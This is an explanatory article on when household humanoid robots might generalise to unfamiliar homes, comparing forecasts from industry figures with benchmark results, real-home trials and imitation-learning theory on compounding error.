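Wang's forecast slipped by more than the year that passed between his two August speeches. The earliest date for the breakthrough moved from August 2026 to August 2028, and the latest from August 2030 to August 2036. The range grew from four years to eight, which The Next Web called "wide enough to accommodate almost any outcome".

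A harder test could explain part of the change in Wang's forecast since August 2025, because completing 80% of all sorts of tasks is more demanding than delivering one bottle. It can't explain the change since November 2025, when the test already had the 80% figure and also required unfamiliar objects. Over the next nine months the test became slightly easier, if anything, but his earliest date still moved from 2026 to 2028.

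Half the period covered by the November forecast has already passed. Wang imagined that "by this time next year" somebody would put a humanoid in a room it had never seen and have it carry out requests. Twelve months later, he told business leaders in Shenzhen that generalisation was still the biggest problem.

Wang was clearly more optimistic again at APEC in Shenzhen. A breakthrough in 2027 would come sooner than the fast case he had given only three months before, and would match what he had hoped for a year earlier. But he gave no new range and did not withdraw the slow case, so his forecast remains two to ten years from August 2026. His Shenzhen remarks are a sign that he now leans towards the near end of that range.

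Wang's February statement is harder to reconcile. He then expected large-scale commercial use by early 2036 at the latest, but in August he allowed for the breakthrough itself to come as late as summer 2036, and adoption can't normally come before the technology it depends on. In February he may have been thinking of factories that use robots for a few fixed jobs, which wouldn't require a robot that can cope with any home. More likely, he uses "ten years at most" loosely, to mean that something will take a while but is certain to happen.

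Either way, the breakthrough and mass adoption are different events. A single laboratory robot could pass the 80% test, but putting robots into millions of homes would also require factories, repair services, safety rules and, as Wang stressed in Shenzhen, far more computing power than most people expect. Even if his fast case is right, a useful household humanoid might not be a common purchase until well into the 2030s.

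### Wang He expects 2028

At the forum where Wang Xingxing gave his keynote, Wang He, the founder and chief technology officer of the Chinese humanoid company Galbot, said he expects the ChatGPT moment in 2028 (陈 and 贺, 2026, *2028年有望迎来具身智能ChatGPT时刻*).

Wang's test for the breakthrough has two parts. First, without any training for the task, a robot should succeed 70 to 80% of the time at things people can do without special learning. Second, someone with no technical skills should be able to give it a little more training and get a high success rate in their own setting.

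Wang He's definition is better than Wang Xingxing's because it gives some indication of which tasks count and offers a way to get from two failures a day to a rate a household could tolerate. But its lower end is easier to reach, since 70% is enough, and it doesn't specify how unfamiliar the place has to be. His date falls at the start of Wang Xingxing's fast case, so the two founders disagree less about when success is possible than about whether to mention a slow case. Wang He expects to succeed by scaling up data and computing power, and he gave no date in case that isn't enough.

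### Elon Musk expects useful robots in about a year

Elon Musk, whose car company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, is the most optimistic of the prominent forecasters. On 18 November 2026 he said that Optimus could be taking out the rubbish, washing dishes and putting them away within 12 to 18 months, or between November 2027 and May 2028 (Zhang, 2026, *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*). He expects heavy industry to come before homes, and promised an unstaged demonstration within a month or two (IT之家, 2026, *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动*). At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December he said he expected "a very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the last quarter of 2027 (KSL, *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*).

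These forecasts don't predict when a robot will pass the 80% test. Musk named three chores but gave no success rate, and didn't say whether the robot would have to do them in a kitchen it had never seen. A robot could fulfil his promise in one house where it had practised and still be far from passing Wang's test.

His forecasting record is also poor, and the promised date has tended to stay about a year away. In April 2024 he said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year, and in July he postponed "genuinely useful" robots to 2025, as Morris (2024) reported for Fortune. In January 2025 he was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by December. In January 2026 he admitted that none were doing useful work in the factories, according to Electrek (2026).

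Tesla does have more to show now. Its Fremont factory reportedly makes hundreds of robots a week, which Tesla keeps for its own production lines and for collecting training data. But that output is evidence only of manufacturing progress. Only a month before he promised the chores, Musk said that Tesla lacked training data and needed 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise in an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, 2026). At Davos in January, he said that public sales would begin by the end of 2027, but only once Tesla was confident of very high reliability and safety (Engadget, *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots*, 2026), a standard that an 80% success rate would hardly meet.

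### Rodney Brooks expects a much longer wait

Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, including one about a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between the furniture. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

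In July 2026 Brooks wrote that the two product dates were "in real danger", because nobody had yet demonstrated the ability in a laboratory. He meant that even his cautious dates might be too early. This robot only has to move around the house, whereas one that passed Wang's test would also have to use its hands. Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040.

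Brooks has a commercial stake too, in a company whose mobile robots work in warehouses and factories, so he is no more neutral than the founders of humanoid companies. He doesn't accept a robot taxi with remote helpers as the driverless car that companies promised, and he would presumably judge a household robot that relied on them the same way. This strict standard explains some of his disagreement with Musk, since a robot that occasionally needs human help could be on sale years before one that never does.

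Wang and Brooks also disagree about how much of the science remains to be done. Wang said in 2025 that the industry knew which direction to take but that nobody had got there yet. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. Both could be right. Two or three years is possible if today's methods need only more data and refinement, but even 2036 could be too early if robots need a new idea, for example about touch. A robot that worked repeatedly in ordinary, cluttered homes during 2027 would be strong evidence against Brooks's present pessimism, though it would not contradict the dates he gave in 2018. If no such robot appeared, Wang's slow case would still allow another nine years.

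## Why do robots that succeed in one room fail in the next?

Wang said that a robot's near-perfect success rate in a familiar setting drops severely after a small change, but he gave no figure. Researchers have measured the drop repeatedly, mostly in simulation, and its size depends heavily on what changes. A policy that works well with a new tablecloth may fail almost every time after somebody moves the camera.

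### Changing one thing at a time

Many of the measurements start from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, for example putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. A full test has 2,000 attempts, 50 at each of 40 tasks, and good VLA models succeed in more than 95% of them. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start. A model can therefore get a very high score by repeating what it practised.

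In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways, one at a time, and tested ten models, some of which were variants of the same model. The ten averaged 91% on the original tasks. In May 2026, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* reported a newer model's results on the same seven changes.

| What changed | Ten models in 2025, average | Best of the ten | Newer model, May 2026 |
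|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 28% | 66% | 70% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31% | 50% | 66% |
| Noise in the camera image | 51% | 79% | 84% |
| Layout of the objects | 61% | 77% | 82% |
| Lighting | 61% | 92% | 98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 84% | 80% |
| Background | 68% | 93% | 93% |

The best-of-ten column combines results from different models, so it overstates how good any single model was in 2025. The newer model still beats those results, but by only a few points when the camera is moved. Its largest gain is when the robot's starting pose changes.

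The order of the rows makes sense because a VLA model learns which arm movement goes with which picture. A new tablecloth changes the colours but leaves the bottle in the same part of the frame. If the camera moves, the bottle appears elsewhere in the frame even though it hasn't moved, so the model may choose a movement that misses it. A new starting pose causes a similar problem because the arm has to take a path that nobody demonstrated. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern across earlier tests, with viewpoint and starting positions usually mattering more than lighting and background.

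A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. When Fei and colleagues moved the outside camera, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time with a wrist camera, compared with 17% for a version without one. When they blacked out the outside camera, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts.

The layout row combines two changes. Adding objects to the table barely affected five of the models, but moving the object that the robot had to pick up reduced success much more. That is a problem in homes, where people rarely put a bottle back in exactly the same place.

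### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three models that scored above 90% on the standard tasks. When the researchers moved the objects or slightly changed the task, the models' success rates fell sharply, in many cases to zero. The best result with moved objects was 38%, which π0.5 achieved on one group of tasks where the other two scored zero.

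They also moved an object step by step away from its usual place. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it was more than 0.2 simulator length units away, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. The arm often went to where the object had been during training.

In other trials, Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing away, and the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement.

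Fei and colleagues found much the same with OpenVLA-OFT. On one group of tasks, its success rate hardly changed when they deleted the instruction. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both on the table, the robot tended to go for the soup, and success fell almost to zero. So the fairly good scores for reworded instructions in 2025 came partly from models on which the words had little influence.

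Imitation learning can easily produce this behaviour. If a scene always comes with the same instruction and the bottle is always in roughly the same place, the policy can match the demonstrations by recognising the scene and reproducing the movement. Reading the instruction and locating the bottle would barely improve its training score.

That is partly a criticism of the benchmark. A model trained in hundreds of rooms, with bottles in many positions, could not succeed by repeating one memorised movement, so the zeros are a poor guide to how the best-trained robots would perform. They may be a better guide to a robot like the one in Unitree's meeting-room video, which had learned mainly in a single room.

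Zhou and colleagues found another weakness that matters for chores. A model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but it failed consistently when a single instruction asked for both.

### The 2026 models fall less far

*RoboSeed* (2026), published in October, reports a milder drop than the "severe" one Wang describes, but its test was much easier than an unfamiliar home because it used small variations on tasks the model had already been trained on. The model succeeded in 96.75% of the standard LIBERO attempts and, without further training, in 80.03% of 10,030 altered ones. That drop of about 17 percentage points was about the same for the longest tasks alone, where success fell from 92% to just under 76%. The 80.03% figure is close to Wang's 80% mark only by coincidence.

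An average like this also hides how much the severity of a change matters. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), from November, applied each change at three strengths. These are some of the results for GR00T N1.7, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia:

| What changed | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| Typing errors in the instruction | 61% | 56% | 43% |
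| Camera position | 63% | 46% | 29% |
| Error in the reported position of the robot's hand | 60% | 34% | 17% |

The same model can do well in one row of the table and fail badly in another. Typing errors hurt performance more than paraphrases did, so the text clearly had some influence on this model's movements, unlike in some of the 2025 models. Success rose from 72% to 82% as the number or prominence of extra objects increased, which is odd and probably reflects the test scenes more than the model.

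All these tests make the change before the robot starts, but in a home, somebody may move the cup while the robot is reaching for it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LIBERO-MAX* by running each of 8,000 cases twice. Both runs were identical until the robot's hand approached the object. Then, in one run, something changed for the rest of the attempt, such as the object's position, its destination, the camera angle or the lighting.

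All fourteen models did worse with the disturbance, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The success rate of the best model, MolmoAct2, fell from 80% to 67%. It failed in about a fifth of the cases it had completed without the disturbance, and the weakest model failed in more than half of its own. Moving the object or its destination lowered success rates by 21 to 52 points, while changes to appearance and clutter mostly lowered them by less than ten.

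The difficulty arises partly because many models plan a batch of movements at once, so the arm may keep following a plan based on the old scene. But Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the models received a new picture, and the gap remained at every setting they tried.

Extra practice in one setting can also make a robot worse elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) gave general-purpose policies further training in simulated rooms, then tested them on eight new objects and eight new scenes. Training on a single task improved performance on that task but often reduced success with unfamiliar objects. Training with many objects improved results on both new objects and new scenes, whereas training in many scenes with one object helped mainly with new scenes. Losing some ability with unfamiliar objects might be acceptable for a factory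 robot that does one job, but it is a serious problem for a household robot.

So "drops severely" was still accurate in late 2026 when the camera or target was moved, but it exaggerates the effect of new lighting or a new tablecloth, at least in simulation.

### From three homes to thirty

Simulated tables are convenient because a computer can run thousands of attempts, but they leave out stairs, narrow gaps beside the bed and most of a home's mess. Trials in real homes are much rarer.

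Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, introduced π0.5 in April 2025 as a model that could work in new homes. Its robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. According to the online explainer *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, there were three test homes, and success in such places had previously been close to zero. The company called the model "far from perfect".

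The strongest trial since then comes from Figure, a Californian humanoid maker. "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area", Adcock (2026), its chief executive, wrote on 17 September, four weeks after Wang's keynote. He also posted four hours of footage. The robots used a model called Helix 2.5 for three chores, with 140 attempts at each. 박 (2026) gives the counts in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*:

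| Chore | What counted as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 | 40% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 | 62% |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread flat | 94 of 140 | 67% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

An attempt earned no partial credit, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy and three for each towel. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and it checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in its training data for the chores. Its staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels in no fixed pattern. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which normally means the judges didn't know which model they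 were watching.

Figure called the trial "zero-shot". The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it for all three chores in other places, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Each chore also had its own version of the model, so nobody could ask the robot to do something else.

A version without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, but otherwise trained in the same way, succeeded in only 35 of the 420 attempts.

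Figure's trial also casts doubt on the first half of Wang's claim, that success approaches 100% in a familiar setting. The company compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, which had learned one of the same chores at the place where it was tested. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate across the 30 homes, with half as much training data for the chore. Helix 2.5 did not exceed 67% on any chore, so the older model can't have been close to perfect even where it had trained. Wang's figure may be right for a short, fixed job, such as moving one part to one tray, but it doesn't seem to hold for a chore with a dozen steps.

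### Is 56% close to the 80% test?

Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or about 56%, which is 99 short of the 336 successes needed to reach 80%. With that many attempts, chance could explain a difference of roughly five percentage points, but not 24.

All-or-nothing scoring understates how well the robots perform individual steps, though. If success with each towel were independent of the others, a 62% chance of finishing all four would mean about 89% per towel. The same calculation gives roughly 94% per toy. The true rates would be lower if failures clustered in awkward rooms, as they probably did. Still, a robot that usually fails to tidy a living room might do quite well at picking up one toy. Wang's test doesn't specify whether "a task" means tidying the whole room or picking up one toy, and the definition could decide whether a robot passes.

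Figure's trial was easier than the test in other respects. The company chose the chores and had trained for them, whereas Wang wants a robot to follow spoken or written instructions for all sorts of tasks. The homes were also rented for the trial, and the 极客公园 reporter who wrote *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The robots succeeded at least once in every home, but the results are totalled by chore, so they don't show whether the robots reached 80% in any one home.

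Two competitors objected to the result. Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that the robots failed almost half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that the figures prove imitation learning doesn't generalise at all, because he thinks a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

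Ensslen's standard is too strict to be useful. By that definition most people don't generalise either, and 8% and 56% would count as the same result. Zhao's objection is better. His company's ACT-2 system folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%, and at that rate it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. The comparison with Figure's test is rough, because one garment per attempt is easier, as 极客公园 notes, and folding towels is different from folding shirts. But a buyer would care whether a robot failed one load in 25 or one in three.

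Figure also ran and scored its own trial. Researchers have set up shared comparisons on physical robots, including RoboArena and RoboChallenge, both cited in *XPolicyLab* (2026). These mostly use laboratory robots, and neither can replace an independent evaluation in 30 lived-in homes.

### New tools, new tasks and new robot bodies

Besides familiar things in new places, a home contains tools the robot has never used, and its owner will ask for jobs that nobody trained the robot to do.

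A demonstration of a robot using unfamiliar tools appeared within a day of Wang's keynote. The American company Generalist taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat on the table and swept with it. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Li (2026), who describes the experiment in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, also reports that the model could attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. These results are hard to explain as memorised movements, but a few good clips don't show how often the robot succeeds.

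Physical Intelligence similarly reported in *π0.7* (April 2026) that its new model can carry out instructions for tasks absent from its training data by recombining skills from other tasks. It also worked on unfamiliar robots. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate, although the company had no folding data for that robot. Experienced human operators controlling the same robot remotely did equally well on their first attempts.

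In one test, a robot's success depended heavily on how its instructions were worded. A robot running π0.7 succeeded in only 5% of early attempts to use an air fryer. After researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task, it succeeded in 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite fault in 2025, when "xxx" worked as well as a real instruction. Sensitivity to wording is the better fault because a user can correct it without retraining the robot, although someone who just wants food cooked won't spend half an hour rewording an instruction.

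By October, companies were making even larger claims. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced a model that controls robots it wasn't trained on, doing unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places, with prices starting at $3 an hour. Transfer between robot bodies is valuable because every command has a different effect on a different arm. *RDT2*, a research project with the same aim, notes that most systems work well only on the hardware and in the settings used to train them.

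Customers who need robots to work dependably still retrain them. On 13 October, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a service described in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the model, or train it further, for their application. This closely matches Wang's complaint that robots need fresh training for every new task. 吴, 路 and colleagues (2026) report that Gao Jiyang of Galaxea compares the process to training a new employee and treats its cost as a measure of generalisation. His comparison is helpful because it measures generalisation in hours and money instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. For example, a robot that needed ten minutes of instruction in each home would fail Wang's test but might still sell.

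Longer tasks remain very difficult even in simulation. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) includes an official re-evaluation of one model on 50 kitchen tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded in 354 of 1,500 attempts, or 23.6%. It succeeded in 48% of attempts on the 18 tasks that involved a single skill, such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap, but only about 10% on the other 32, which combined several skills. It failed all 30 attempts to arrange the tea things. These results come from one model, which is not the strongest available, but they fit the pattern expected from multiplying the success rates of separate steps.

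### A language model with no robot training

By mid-September people were connecting OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, to robot arms. This tested Wang's claim in a new way, because Astra hadn't been trained in one room with one set of objects and so had no memorised movement to repeat.

Wang He's company, Galbot, ran the broadest set of trials, all in simulation. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the company tested Astra on ten tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, most of which involved finding the right object and putting it somewhere with one arm. None of the models had trained on these tasks. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for π0.5.

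The tasks in a second benchmark, RoboDojo, required two arms and included folding clothes and building a tower. Galbot deliberately chose mostly difficult ones. Astra alone succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts. It succeeded 24 times when it checked and corrected movements from a version of π0.5 that had trained on the tasks. Galbot estimated that this version would have succeeded about 16% of the time by itself. Astra changed or supplied only 14% of the combined system's movements, but these made a large difference.

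The simulation paused while Astra computed its next move, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. For one 30-second attempt at walking, Galbot called the model 250 times at an average of 40 seconds a call, for a total of nearly three hours. The 50 RoboDojo attempts with Astra alone used 1.13 billion tokens, or almost 23 million per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments AI companies usually charge by.

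Results with physical arms are uneven in the same way. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). When the data company Toloka tested it on choosing the right object with a two-armed robot, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, at about $5 per attempt, compared with 30% for conventional control software (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). In November, a harder test called Robots' Last Exam presented ten workplace scenes, including making milk tea and working a till. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation (新浪科技, 2026, *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」*).

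These results qualify Wang's account more than those from the 30 homes do. His claim that no robot could be relied on for ordinary work in an unfamiliar place still held in late 2026. But he described a single weakness, and there now appear to be at least two. Robots struggle to work out what an instruction means and where an object is after something has moved, and they also struggle to handle the object once they reach it. The best language models have become good at the first task, although they are too slow and expensive to run a household robot alone.

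Xu Huazhe, founder of the robot company 破壳机器人, made a similar distinction after testing Astra, as 母 (2026) reports in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*. Earlier general-purpose models could bring an arm near a pair of chopsticks, but the arm then moved aimlessly. With Astra, the arm picked the chopsticks up from the table, turned them and handed them over. It couldn't push anything with them, stack boxes or fold clothes.

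## Do robots fail because of the last few millimetres?

Wang blames failures in unfamiliar places on the mismatch between a robot's AI model and the physical world. In the reports by 吴 and colleagues and Asia Business Daily, his argument has four steps:

1. A language model reads and writes digital codes, so nothing goes missing between the text and the model.
2. A robot has to measure the world and move things in it, and every measurement and movement carries some error.
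3. The robot can't remove the error at the end. It may look about to succeed, but "at the final moment it cannot correct small errors" or make use of touch.
4. Robots therefore succeed less often than language models and generalise less well.

The claims about measurement and movement are true, but the conclusion is weak because Wang also says that success approaches 100% in a fixed setting. The robot's cameras and motors are no more accurate there than elsewhere, so measurement error alone can't explain why it succeeds in one room and fails in another.

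The argument becomes coherent if we add that a policy can learn during training to compensate for constant errors. If a camera sits slightly crooked, every demonstration pairs a crooked picture with a movement that worked, so the policy learns movements that suit the crooked camera. In another room, with a different camera angle, the same compensation sends the hand to the wrong place. On this account, however, the failure is due as much to narrow training as to imprecision.

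### One grasp, from camera to contact

Suppose a robot reaches for a plastic bottle 6.5 cm wide with a gripper that opens to 8 cm. A perfectly centred gripper has 7.5 mm to spare on each side. The errors in this table are illustrative and don't come from a particular robot:

| Stage | Source of error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | One pixel, if 450 pixels cover 90 cm of table | 2 mm |
| Joint readings | Half a degree at the shoulder, with the arm out 60 cm | 5 mm |
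| Model's choice of movement | Inconsistent demonstrations | 10 mm |
| Rounding of that movement | A 10 cm range divided into 256 steps | 0.2 mm at most |
| Motors | The arm sags under its own weight | 3 mm |

This example uses the inputs and timing of π0.6, the VLA model that Xu, Springenberg and colleagues used in *RL Token* (2026). The model receives up to four camera images, a written instruction and the state of the robot's joints. The images locate the bottle only to within about a pixel, and reflections on clear plastic make it harder to locate. The joint readings indicate where the hand is. An error in the shoulder reading throws off that position more than an equal error at the wrist, because the whole length of the arm magnifies it.

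The model uses these inputs to produce an action chunk, a batch of 50 small movements that lasts one second. It learned to do this from human operators, who never repeat a movement exactly. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's guess, based on videos, that robots trained this way are accurate to within about 1 to 3 cm. The table uses 1 cm. Some models also round each movement to the nearest of a fixed set of values, but with 256 values the rounding hardly matters.

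The robot might carry out the first 20 movements before it uses a new picture, which takes 0.4 seconds. In that time, a bottle sliding at 5 cm a second would travel 2 cm.

A low-level controller turns each target position into a force at the joint. A common type, the proportional-derivative or PD controller, uses this rule:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

A low Kp makes the arm gentle, but it sags below its target unless something else compensates for its weight. Raising Kp makes the arm more accurate, but it also hits things harder. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how these settings affect the growth of a model's prediction errors during a movement. The same policy could therefore work better on one arm than on another.

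If the camera, joint and motor errors are independent, they combine to a typical error of √(2² + 5² + 3²), or about 6 mm. If the combined error follows a bell curve, the gripper would hit the bottle in a little over a fifth of attempts. Adding the model's 10 mm error raises that to about half. On these numbers, what the policy has learned matters more than the quality of the sensors and motors.

In practice the robot can correct part of the error as the hand approaches, because it keeps getting new pictures. The last centimetre is harder because the fingers may hide the bottle, and once they touch it, a picture shows little about how hard they are squeezing. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) traces failed grasps of small features, such as a zip tab, mostly to misalignments of less than a centimetre or errors in the rotation of the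 wrist. The gripper misses the object, slips off it or knocks it aside. So Wang is right that the last few millimetres are a weak point.

### How one mistake leads to others

An error in the middle of a task can also lead to more errors later. If the hand drifts 2 cm off course, the camera image no longer resembles anything in the demonstrations, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong, and the image after that differs from the demonstrations even more. Researchers call this compounding error.

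Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad it can get in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator encountered. Over a task of T steps, where each step can cost at most 1, the policy's cost compared with the demonstrator's satisfies

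extra cost ≤ T² × ε

The square comes from assuming that the policy never recovers from a mistake. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), the first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and all T − t + 1 steps from there on are counted as lost.

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy loses about 4.9 steps on average over 100 steps, which is two seconds of movement for π0.6. Over 200 steps it loses about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A policy that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only 0.1 steps over 100 and 0.2 over 200.

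Some tasks do behave this badly, as Ross and colleagues note, but many allow recovery. In their remedy, DAgger, the learned policy runs, and the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. Training then starts again with those answers added to the data. The number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If the expert couldn't, the corrections may not help.

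This theory doesn't support Wang's contrast with language, because it applies to text too. A program that predicts the next item in a sequence from its own previous outputs can go off course in the same way, and Ross and colleagues cite an example in which its mistakes grow with the square of the sequence's length.

### Why exact symbols might matter

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) offers the best formal support for Wang. A language model can choose exactly the right word, but a robot that should move 10 mm might move 9.98 or 10.01 mm. If only an exact match counts, practically every movement is a mistake, so the error rate ε is close to 1 and the classical bound gives no useful guarantee.

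Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured how far each movement was from the right one. When actions are discrete, like words or chess moves, earlier work had shown that compounding grows at most as a power of the number of steps, and that a suitable training method can sometimes eliminate it. For continuous actions, they constructed problems in which the error during use is at least

C × min(1.05^H × ε, cap)

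H is the number of steps, and ε is now the error a good learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own data. C is a constant, and the cap depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. It overtakes H² only after about 220 steps, or a little over four seconds at 50 movements a second. The 1.05 comes from the constructed problem, not from robot measurements, so it doesn't predict how fast a real arm's errors would grow.

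The result is surprising because any disturbance to the physical system in the proof would die away if the robot did nothing. The robot's attempts at correction make the error grow. This is like learning to drive from someone who never leaves the centre of the lane, in a car whose steering might be wired backwards. The demonstrations are identical either way, so the learner can't tell which way to turn the wheel after drifting.

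A simplified version with one dimension shows the dilemma:

next error = s × r × current error + correction

Here r is slightly more than 1, and s is either +1 or −1, but the robot doesn't know which. If it corrects by k times the current error, the error changes by a factor of |r + k| in one case and |r − k| in the other. No choice of k brings both below 1. (In this version, unlike the full proof, the error also grows if the robot does nothing.)

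The main proof needs several assumptions:

- The robot doesn't know in advance how the physical system will respond to its actions.
- It learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations, with no practice and no further help.
- Its policy responds smoothly to the current state, chooses one movement at a time, and either has no randomness or has the same randomness everywhere.

Dropping one of the proof's assumptions can remove the problem, and robot developers routinely drop at least one. Action chunks help because the robot commits to several movements at a time and doesn't react to every small deviation. Diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers, have more complicated randomness than the proof allows. On a simulated task built from the proof, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a diffusion policy did better than ordinary imitation, and that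 chunks of four or eight movements improved it further. The ordinary policy got worse in use even as it matched the demonstrations more closely. The task is artificial enough that random movements beat every learned policy.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the physical system is stable by itself. They argue that a low-level controller that follows target hand positions makes an arm stable in this sense. For less stable systems, they add small random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations so that the data include recoveries. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that for some unstable systems, no method can avoid exponential growth by learning from ordinary demonstrations alone, so some change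 of this kind is necessary. A humanoid standing on two legs is unstable without active balance, but its balance software usually learns through practice in simulation, so Simchowitz's result doesn't apply to it.

### Does compounding error explain real robots?

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy now uses action chunks. The exponential result therefore applies to policies without them, which few companies would put on a robot.

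Their experiments also indicate that compounding error is only one of several things that chunks improve. On 90 simulated household tasks, they compared ordinary chunks with a policy that chose one movement at a time from an old observation, and the delayed policy did as well or better. One reason is that human operators react late, so a movement in the demonstrations was easiest to predict from what the camera had recorded ten steps before. Using older observations also reduced compounding error, but in other settings these two effects didn't account for the whole benefit of chunks. The rest came from a kind of averaging, because a chunked policy behaves like a combination of policies that each learned to act on a different delay.

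*To Distill or Decide?* (2025), however, found that errors grew strongly with task length, whereas earlier work on similar tasks had found little growth when the policy could represent what the expert did. The paper suggests this is because a policy's inability to copy the expert may matter more than a shortage of examples. A grasp could easily have this problem, since an operator may react to something that the robot's inputs don't include, and extra demonstrations won't add the missing information.

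Many VLA models convert movements into tokens, as language models do with text, but movements are continuous and have to be rounded. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that this rounding adds an error that no amount of data removes. The error grows only moderately with the length of the task if the physical system is stable and the policy is smooth. Text needs no such rounding because it already consists of symbols.

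### Failures at the wrong bottle

Exact coding doesn't prevent failures of understanding. Brooks points out that language models still strongly tend to make things up, although the text reaches them intact. The problem is even clearer in robots, whose written instructions also arrive as exact symbols. The 2025 models described earlier made nearly the same movement when researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx". A more accurate arm would still have reached for the wrong object. It seems likelier that language models cope with unfamiliar requests because they trained on varied text than because their inputs are digital.

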